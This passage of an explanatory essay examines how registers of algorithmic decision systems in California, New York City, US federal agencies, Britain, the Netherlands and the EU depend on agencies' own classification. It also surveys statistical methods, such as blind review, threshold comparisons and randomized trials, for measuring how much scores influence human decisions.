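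Comparing outcomes across customers also helps show how much the customers decide. If one landlord accepts 80 percent of applicants who score 590 and another accepts 30 percent, the landlords clearly influence the decision. If almost all landlords reject applicants who score 599 and accept those who score 601, their freedom to decide otherwise is probably nominal. The comparison must use applicants with the same score, because overall acceptance rates also vary with who applies and how many apartments are vacant.

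A customer also needs information to make a real choice. A landlord can't sensibly choose between thresholds of 580 and 600 without knowing how many good tenants each would exclude, and the vendor may be the only one with enough data to estimate that. A vendor that says its customers decide should be able to show what it told them about the settings. It probably also has logs of which customers changed a default and when, so it is usually best placed to prove that they really chose.

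## Inventories and registers that rely on self-classification

An inventory or register is an official list of the decision systems that organizations report using. In principle, it lets legislators, reporters and the public find out what software an agency uses without suing it. An agency typically lists its software, decides which programs meet the legal definition, and reports those to a central office, which may question the agency's answers or simply publish them.

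An agency's description of a system matters most when the agency itself decides whether the system meets the inventory's definition. An official at the invented benefits office who thinks of the fraud scores as "a database of claims" will leave them off the form. The central office then receives the answer "none", the same answer it would get from an office with no scoring software.

### California's empty list

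The California Department of Technology sent its first survey to 204 state agencies in 2024. The form quoted the legal definition of a high-risk system, and the department emailed weekly reminders before the deadline. In January 2025 it announced that 198 agencies had answered and none had reported a high-risk system. The department filled much of its report with general advice about decision systems and cited fraud detection as an example of how useful their predictions can be.

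California's unemployment office, the Employment Development Department, used software to give applicants fraud scores. The department told the California State Auditor that it hired Thomson Reuters in December 2020 to check its data against industry-standard measures of fraud. Between Christmas and New Year, after the software had scored applicants, the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people. Some 600,000 of those claims, more than half, later proved legitimate, according to a state analysis cited by CalMatters.

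A later CalMatters story puts the number of people whose benefits the office paused at 600,000, but the larger figure fits better with what the office reported at the time. According to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, the office suspended 1.4 million claims in late 2020 and told 1.1 million people to verify their identities. By mid-February, about 409,000 had done so and about 454,000 had never opened the email. Some of those 454,000 were probably fraudsters, but others may have had valid claims and missed the email.

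The office might still have answered the 2024 survey truthfully, because the survey asked about systems used within the past year and the office could have stopped using the scores by then. It refused to tell CalMatters whether it had stopped, saying the answer could help criminals. The corrections department also reported nothing, but it doesn't have the same explanation because it had used COMPAS for at least a decade.

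Other state documents seemed hard to reconcile with the empty list. A bill proposed in 2024 would have required agencies to assess the risks of algorithms that make "consequential" decisions about people. Legislative staff concluded in three separate analyses that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. CalMatters' anonymous source saw little difference between the systems covered by the bill and those covered by the survey, and asked how assessing them could cost so much if the state had none. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said he couldn't fully explain it, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. That could account for some of the cost, but probably not all of it.

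### The second list and its four questions

For its June 2026 report, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, this time counting the state university system once instead of campus by campus. Four agencies reported eight high-risk systems between them. Six were in use:

- COMPAS, which scores prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan;
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether they will reoffend;
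- a tool that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole;
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in remote university exams;
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written assignments;
- the unemployment office's Thomson Reuters fraud software.

The seventh, still in development, checks whether cannabis packaging would appeal to children. The eighth was a university's trial of a language model for screening job applications, which it dropped in October 2025.

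The department attributed the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, which included meetings with agencies. It used four questions in its follow-up:

1. Does the agency use the features that make the software a decision system, or has it at least turned them on?
2. Does the system materially affect people in a legal or similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect, such as housing, employment or criminal justice?
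4. Did the system produce a simplified output "used for immediate decision making", or a more complex one that fed into "a more comprehensive review process" before anyone acted?

The first three questions are reasonable, but the fourth adds a condition that is not in the law. The department says it derived its questions from the statute. The statute does refer to "simplified output", but it covers any such output that assists or replaces a human decision, whether that decision is immediate or follows a long review.

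The question also combines two issues, how simple the output is and how soon someone acts on it. Many of the systems in this account produce a simple output that enters a longer review. A fraud score, for example, is one number, even if a caseworker then spends an hour on the file. An official with such a system can't answer the question properly and may conclude that the review takes the system outside the law.

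There is no sign that this happened in 2026. The unemployment office called its fraud score one of many factors and said that staff review all its output, but the system is still on the list. Turnitin is also listed, although the university requires a person to review every flagged assignment before disciplining a student. The department may have used the question only to start a conversation. Even so, it would do better to ask whether anyone uses the output when making the decision, which is closer to the statute.

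A larger weakness is that the department's published procedure describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can identify systems that don't belong on the list, but not systems that are missing from it. Agencies could add a system after the deadline, and the corrections department and the unemployment office did change their answers. Press coverage, clearer instructions or a private conversation may have prompted the changes, but the procedure doesn't explain them.

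Suppose that 20 of 180 agencies in another state use a high-risk system, but only 8 report one. Another 6 report systems that do not qualify. If the central office interviews all 14 and removes the 6 mistakes, every remaining entry is correct, but the list is missing 12 of the 20 agencies. The office would learn much more by also interviewing 30 of the 166 agencies that answered "none", picked at random. It would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one of the 12, which would show that the "none" answers were unreliable.

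#### The agencies that withdrew entries

Six agencies reported seven systems as high-risk and then withdrew the reports. The Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal and published the agencies' reasons. Most registers do not include such reasons.

Most of the reasons for the withdrawals look sound. The transportation department withdrew Traffic Mobility Insights and a tool concerning vulnerable road users because they inform general research and don't produce findings about individuals. The state's stem cell agency withdrew a cybersecurity program. The California Science Center has a camera system with automated features, but confirmed that it had turned them off and had no plans to turn them on. The finance department uses its tool to analyze bills, which affect people only after legislators vote on them. Officials probably reported some of these out of caution, and leaving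 them in would have made the list less useful.

The Department of Rehabilitation, which helps people with disabilities find work, gave a less convincing reason for withdrawing a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling. It said that the system doesn't materially affect anyone and uses only "compilations of data", which the law excludes. But the law expressly covers processes derived from data analytics and statistical modeling, which the system's name suggests it uses. Despite its name, the software could be no more than a set of charts for managers. Readers can't tell, because the agency didn't describe what the system produces or who uses it.

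The health care access agency's reasons for withdrawing its funding portal were also partly about technique. In their statements, only these two agencies did not mention consulting the Department of Technology first.

The transportation department also changed the legal test slightly. It wrote that Traffic Mobility Insights doesn't "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, although the statute requires only that a system "assist" them. Nothing suggests that anyone noticed the added word, which made no difference for a traffic research tool but could have determined whether the statute covered a system that scores people.

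#### What the entries leave out

The published entries are an improvement on an empty list. Each names the decision the system contributes to and the categories of personal data it uses, and most explain how to contest the result. According to the COMPAS entry, for example, a high score for substance abuse "triggers a referral" to treatment, and a counselor who thinks a score is misleading can override it.

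None of the entries gives an override rate, even where the agency has one. The corrections department runs an "Override/Underride Report" to check how closely agents follow its parole violation tool's recommendations. The inventory mentions the report as a safeguard but doesn't include its figures. The unemployment office's entry describes the fraud software as generating "actionable leads" and supporting requests for more information. It doesn't mention whether payments stop while claimants respond. Stopping payments in this way was the main harm in 2020.

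The law also leaves out courts, local governments and school districts. CalMatters notes that the report omits the governor's generative AI pilots and the state university's contract for ChatGPT, though a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't meet the definition unless someone used it to help make a decision about a person.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 does not create a central register. Employers that use a covered hiring tool must publish a yearly bias audit on their own websites and tell candidates about the tool. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

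In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 of these employers that had openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

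These low numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer has complied. They can count the employers that publish an audit, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many were required to publish one.

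The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One of the 26 used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is arguably a success for the law. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Several had posted statements that they didn't use automated tools or didn't rely on them "solely". Not relying solely on a tool doesn't exempt an employer, because the law can also cover a tool that outweighs every other factor.

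The sample consists mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though it may have stopped using the tool. Publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone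 who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so it is often safer for an employer to decide that the law doesn't apply.

Even a published audit may not reveal a disparity. The city lets vendors pool data from many employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge different jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. For each job, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one is 0.6, but the pooled audit shows 80 men and 80 women advancing, a ratio of 1.

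#### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has ruled on the potential violations, and one company could account for several.

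Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. The city had taken their names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. So both the city and the state auditors were checking employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, or at least behaved as if it did. The gap between 1 and 17 shows that the city had checked those employers poorly, but neither check covered the employers that had decided they were exempt.

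The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and few people complained. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who don't know that software has scored them can't complain about it, so even a working hotline would produce few complaints.

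The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including more interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why complaints are so rare. This considerably weakens its claim about noncompliance, because it would have seen little evidence however common the problem was. *Null Compliance* had argued that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it.

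The department may now be more active. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* warned businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The department would have to examine some employers that have published nothing to find out how well the hiring law works.

State auditors reported in 2026 that New York City's government also relied on its agencies to report the AI tools they use and still had no complete inventory of them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city says its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June, but by September the city had announced little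 beyond funding for six positions.

### Federal agencies and the "principal basis"

US federal agencies, except for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. The inventory is much broader than California's because agencies must list nearly all their uses of AI, not only those they consider high-risk. An agency that minimizes a system's role therefore usually still lists it, but without the "high-impact" label that would require extra safeguards.

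The totals partly reflect how agencies report. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It had started to include research projects it previously left out.

*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), requires an agency to describe each system's purpose, expected benefits and outputs, and to answer a multiple-choice question on whether the use is high-impact. If the agency answers yes and has fully deployed the system, it must answer nine more questions, including whether it has tested the system, trained the people who operate it, and given those affected a way to appeal. OMB doesn't ask how often staff depart from the output or how much the output affects their decisions.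 It reviews submissions against its list of required fields, so a misleading answer can pass if the field is filled in.

Memorandum M-25-21, the policy behind these inventories, presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact. An agency can overcome the presumption by deciding that its system's output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The inventory labels these cases "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". Agencies gave 110 systems this label and classified 445 as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

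Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified the label by saying their system wasn't the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

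Friedler's question is easier to answer because an official can confirm that caseworkers see a score. To judge whether the score is a principal basis for their decisions, an agency needs to know how much the score influences caseworkers, and the inventory doesn't show that agencies measured this before answering. Some of the agencies' 110 decisions may well be right. For example, a tool that sorts incoming mail at a hospital might fall under a presumption about health care without influencing anyone's treatment.

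Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. The timing suggests that some agencies found it easier to reclassify a system than to meet the requirements. It could also mean that the deadline made officials examine their systems properly for the first time. An agency that keeps the label can ask its chief AI officer to waive a safeguard, but it must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of its reasons. OMB's list of inventory fields does not include a reason for removing the label.

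The high-impact label is also a poor way to compare agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reports more high-impact uses than any other agency, while the Department of Health and Human Services has the most AI uses overall and classifies very few as high-impact. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so it probably has more risky systems, but it may also be applying the definition more honestly. A ranking that treated fewer high-impact systems as better would favor the agencies that interpret the definition most narrowly.

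Some descriptions are too vague for a reader to check the classification. The Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A summary of a phone call and a list of suspects would both fit that description.

#### What outside auditors found

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked for AI systems missing from the inventories. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the tax agency's inventory omitted several AI tools that agency officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries also failed to explain how the tool would benefit the agency. GAO attributed these gaps to weak processes and poor internal communication, which is plausible given that the agency had recently lost many skilled staff.

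The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its officials believed until 2023 that it had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov, even though it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programs and pandemic relief. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Officials told GAO that all seven were in early development, MeriTalk reports. That doesn't fit the agency's earlier acknowledgment, although it may have stopped using the fraud detection tools.

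GAO reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five had provided comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data.

GAO could find missing systems because it can question officials and request documents, while a central office that only collects forms mostly learns what agencies choose to report. It could still compare the forms with records made for other purposes. In California, for instance, the state auditor's website carried the unemployment office's own statement about hiring Thomson Reuters, and anyone checking the answer "none" could have asked about it. A contract doesn't prove that an agency uses the software, as Porat pointed out, but it is a good reason to ask.

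### Britain, the Netherlands and the European Union

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers people's part in decisions more directly. It applies to central government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Departments use its template to explain how a tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives the decision-maker, what staff then decide or review, and how someone can appeal. A department has to think about the tool's functional role to complete the template, but it also judges whether the tool's influence is significant enough to need a record. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made the standard mandatory for its departments.

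The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 as a voluntary scheme. By 2025, public bodies had published hundreds of entries, including many for simple rule-based software. The form has a field on human intervention that the organization fills in itself. This field is useful, but a body can complete it with one sentence saying that an employee always makes the final decision, as the entry for the benefits tool Avola does. The Dutch list is much longer than the British one, though possibly only because its rules for inclusion are looser.

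The EU's database for high-risk AI systems differs from these registers because vendors must also register systems that they consider exempt under Article 6(3) of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments kept this requirement. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the entry must name the condition for exemption that the vendor relies on and briefly summarize its reasons. National authorities can evaluate the system, reclassify it, and fine a vendor that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

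| List | What it asks about the human role | Who checks the classification | Systems listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | What decision the system contributes to, and how people can contest it | The Department of Technology, for agencies that report a system | 6 in use (June 2026) |
| New York City hiring law | Nothing, though coverage depends on it | The city, mainly after complaints | No central list; 18 audits among 391 employers (2023) |
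| US federal inventory | Operator training and appeals, for deployed high-impact uses | The agency itself; GAO in occasional audits | 3,611, of which 445 high-impact (2025) |
| UK standard | How the tool fits into the decision, and what staff review | The department itself judges whether a tool is in scope | 33 (January 2025) |
| Dutch register | What human intervention takes place | The organization itself | Hundreds (2025) |
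| EU database | For exempt systems, which exemption applies and why | National authorities, which can reclassify a system | Too early for a meaningful count |

The EU's approach addresses the weakness in California's interviews and New York's missing audits by putting some of the "no" answers on record. A regulator or a rival vendor can read the stated reason and compare it with the product's advertising. The federal label for 110 systems and California's list of withdrawals work similarly, but they include only systems that an agency first reported or that fell under a presumption.

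The database will still have gaps. A vendor that believes its product falls outside the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, has no exemption to claim and registers nothing. Entries for policing, migration and border control systems go into a section closed to the public. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but private companies that buy them generally don't have to. A rejected job applicant might find a vendor's software in the database, but not which employers used it to score her. Most duties for the listed high-risk uses begin only in December 2027, so nobody can yet tell how carefully vendors will explain their exemptions or how often authorities will challenge them.

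## Measuring how much a system decides

None of these registers requires an organization to report how much its system changes decisions. Several methods can measure it, but the most reliable ones need the organization's cooperation.

### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims and its software flags 2,000 of them. Staff look at every claim. They reject 1,900 of the flagged claims and 400 of the other 8,000. The agreement rate is

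(flagged and rejected + unflagged and paid) ÷ all claims = (1,900 + 7,600) ÷ 10,000 = 95%.

To find out how many of these decisions the software changed, the manager runs a blind review. She picks 200 flagged claims at random, removes the flags, and mixes in 200 unflagged claims so that nobody can guess which are which. Staff who have never seen these claims reject 90 of the 200 flagged ones, or 45 percent. At that rate, they would have rejected about 900 of the 2,000 flagged claims without the software's help. The number of rejections the flag accounts for is

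flagged claims × (rejection rate with the flag − rejection rate in blind review) = 2,000 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 1,000.

A second office has the same totals, but its blind reviewers reject 186 of 200 flagged claims, or 93 percent. The flag adds only 2,000 × (0.95 − 0.93) = 40 rejections there. Although the two offices' ordinary records are identical, the software decides about half of the flagged claims in the first office and hardly any in the second.

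With a sample of 200 claims, the standard error of the first office's blind rejection rate is 3.5 percentage points, using the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 38 to 52 percent, so the flag accounts for between 860 and 1,140 rejections. In the second office, the standard error is 1.8 points. The flag could have added as many as 110 rejections or prevented as many as 30, so it may have had no effect. Reviewing four times as many claims would halve these margins.

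The calculation so far covers only flagged claims, but the absence of a flag can also influence staff by reassuring them. Suppose the first office's blind reviewers reject 10 percent of the unflagged claims, compared with 5 percent in normal work. The software then caused 1,000 rejections and prevented about 400, so it changed at least 1,400 decisions, even though the total number of rejections rose by only 600.

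### Agreement and override rates

Staff and software can agree often even when the software doesn't influence staff. Most claims may be easy, so both would reach the same decision. Even if staff in the example rejected 23 percent of claims at random, they would match the software about 66 percent of the time, because both would approve most claims.

Developers also often train software on the decisions of the staff who will use it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues studied a selective US university whose software predicts admission from the university's past choices. Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in, but that would be true even if no admissions officer had read the scores.

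Override rates are more useful when split by direction, because a combined rate can hide a large imbalance. The ICE officers, for example, often rejected advice to release people but almost never rejected advice to detain them. Splitting the rate still doesn't distinguish the two invented offices, because staff in both paid 100 of 2,000 flagged claims and rejected 400 of 8,000 unflagged ones, an override rate of 5 percent in each direction. The low override rates from Poland and Spain have the same problem.

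A high override rate doesn't guarantee good review either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Time per case

The average time per case is the staff hours spent on review divided by the number of cases. It shows how carefully staff could have examined the files. If the average is 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, they can't have read the medical records in most cases. Longer averages are harder to interpret, partly because the time can be spread very unevenly across cases. An official who spends 10 seconds on each of 90 files and half an hour on each of 10 others averages just over three minutes.

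Hurried approval also happens without software. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, after checking that the paperwork meets legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates from workload figures that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend four minutes on each such case, in which they have to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the study examined, although 6 had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

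These attorneys reviewed the files manually. If the court had used an algorithm, a reporter might well have blamed it for the four-minute reviews. Short review times are good evidence that a human check is weak, but other evidence is needed to show that the software is in effect making the decisions.

### The jump at a threshold

A claim that scores 69 is usually much like one that scores 71, but if the threshold is 70, only the second gets a flag. If staff reject 30 percent of claims just below the threshold and 50 percent just above it, the flag probably caused the 20-point difference. This method is called regression discontinuity:

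effect of the flag = rejection rate just above the threshold − rejection rate just below it.

It requires exact scores and decisions for many cases near the threshold, but nobody has to run an experiment.

Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff produced a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison. Judges rejected these recommendations more often than not, but the score still changed outcomes for people near the cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

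Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentencing before and after Virginia adopted the tool. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects canceled out. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

The Virginia result applies to people near the cutoff and is weak evidence about those with very high or very low scores. The method also measures the effect of the category, not of the exact score. If judges see the exact score and become slightly harsher with each extra point, the score may influence every sentence without producing a jump anywhere.

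Another problem is that more than one thing can change at the same threshold. The 2011 Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk assessment also recommended that they not require money bail from defendants whose risk level was low or moderate. The levels themselves were older. A defendant with 14 or more points was "high" risk both before and after the law, and a judge might treat that word as a reason for money bail even without a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, dealt with this by subtracting the earlier jump from the later one:

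effect of the recommendation = jump after the law − jump before the law.

Before the law, judges could ignore the risk levels. After adjusting for that change, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the threshold. Judges could depart from the recommendation just by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, because they already had access to the risk level. Albright argues that it affected their decisions by reducing the blame they would face if a released defendant committed a crime. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it. If Albright is right, a deployer that describes its tool as merely providing information leaves out one of the main ways a recommendation can influence decisions.

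The threshold method doesn't suit some scores. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives the example of a simple model that can produce only three different scores, which leaves no cases close to the threshold. Hospitals can have too many scores, because their software may recalculate a patient's risk many times during one stay. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines the practice of using each patient's highest score. An alert can lead to treatment that stops the score from rising further, so the patients just above the threshold may include some who would otherwise have become much sicker, in which case they aren't comparable with the patients just below it.

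Staff can also spoil the comparison by adjusting what they enter. If Polish clerks chose answers to give someone a particular profile, the people on either side of the cutoff would differ in ways the records don't show.

### A fault in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives child welfare hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The workers decide which reports to investigate. When the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in foster care, it labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

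After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the data behind the scores, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. An agency could hardly justify doing this on purpose, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to test whether workers noticed. The study recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done. Its data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

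The tool changed the workers' decisions. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, compared with 71 percent afterward. The county investigated about 45 percent of all reports in both periods, probably because it had no capacity for more. The extra investigations of high-scoring families therefore meant fewer for others.

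But the workers did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest.

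This is some of the best evidence that human review can work, because it comes from experienced staff handling real calls. It is less clear how much the workers protected families whose scores were too high. They still investigated more than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, and nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without the label. The fault also didn't affect families at random, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones.

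Conditions in Allegheny County were favorable too. Workers heard the details of the call and could look up the records the software used to calculate the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

### Showing the output in some cases and withholding it in others

The most reliable method is an experiment. The software scores every case, but staff see its output only in a randomly chosen half. Random choice makes the two halves alike on average, so the difference between them shows what the output did:

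effect of the output = rejection rate when staff see it − rejection rate when they don't.

Researchers should calculate this separately for cases with and without a flag, because the two effects can go in opposite directions.

A team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai and the legal scholar D. James Greiner ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published interim counts for 1,891 cases, from which these percentages follow:

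| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of the cases in which the judge never saw it. Showing the judge the recommendation raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, to 75.5 percent. A reporter who obtained only the 75.5 percent figure could easily have concluded that the PSA was making most of the decisions.

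The last row shows why Lee and colleagues can describe an earlier analysis of this trial as finding little overall impact on decisions. The PSA changed who got cash bail but barely changed the share of defendants who got it, because it led to more cash bail for some people and less for others. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

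A similar trial in Utah makes the agreement rate look even less informative. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases when they couldn't see the PSA, compared with 46.1 percent when they could. The published figures imply that judges matched the recommendation about 42 percent of the time without seeing it and 48 percent of the time when they saw it.

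The agreement rate was 48 percent in Utah and 75.5 percent in Wisconsin, but showing judges the PSA raised it by about 6 percentage points in both places. The gap between the two rates mostly reflects how harsh the judges already were.

#### Varying which score staff see

Lee and colleagues used a different design in the university's 2022 admissions cycle. Deliberately showing officers an unfairly low score would have harmed applicants, so the researchers built two models with similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score to display for each of 19,545 applications. The models put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For these applicants, chance determined whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score.

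Seeing the higher score increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. Their conclusion is fair, and the result is good evidence for the university's claim that officers treated the score as one input among many.

The result doesn't rule out a modest influence. The 95 percent interval runs from a decrease of about 0.2 percentage points to an increase of about 1.1. About 4 percent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The design also can't show what would have happened if officers had seen no score. Officers could use the scores to choose which applications to read first, for example, and both models might have affected that order in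 similar ways.

### Language models that review and summarize files

A language model that makes recommendations can be tested like any other system. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for reviewing the Los Angeles debt cases. It judges whether a file meets each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

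The students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average, and they took 25.9 percent less time. Less time per case therefore doesn't always mean worse review. The assistant helped most where the evidence was scattered across many pages. Accuracy on the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued too late, rose from 78 to 88 percent.

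Worledge and colleagues also measured over-reliance directly. Among the requirements the assistant judged wrongly, they counted those where students without it were right but students with it repeated its mistake. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but showed some over-reliance across the requirements. This count is closer than an override rate to what a deployer needs when it presents human review as a safeguard, because an override rate includes cases where the reviewer was wrong.

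The students had a checklist and 10 minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys average four minutes. With less time, the attorneys might check fewer citations, but their experience may make them better than students at spotting a bad recommendation.

#### A summary with no recommendation

A summary is much harder to test because it gives staff nothing to accept or override. The UK Home Office has piloted a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the model as an aid that does not replace any part of the decision-making process. Staff with the summaries spent 23 fewer minutes reviewing each transcript, a 32 percent reduction.

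Norris (2026) says in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, that staff must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. That could be consistent with the saving if they read the transcript once and use the summary to refresh their memory later. But if some of them read the summary in place of parts of the transcript, they decide without whatever the model left out of those parts. The evaluation doesn't show which of these happened.

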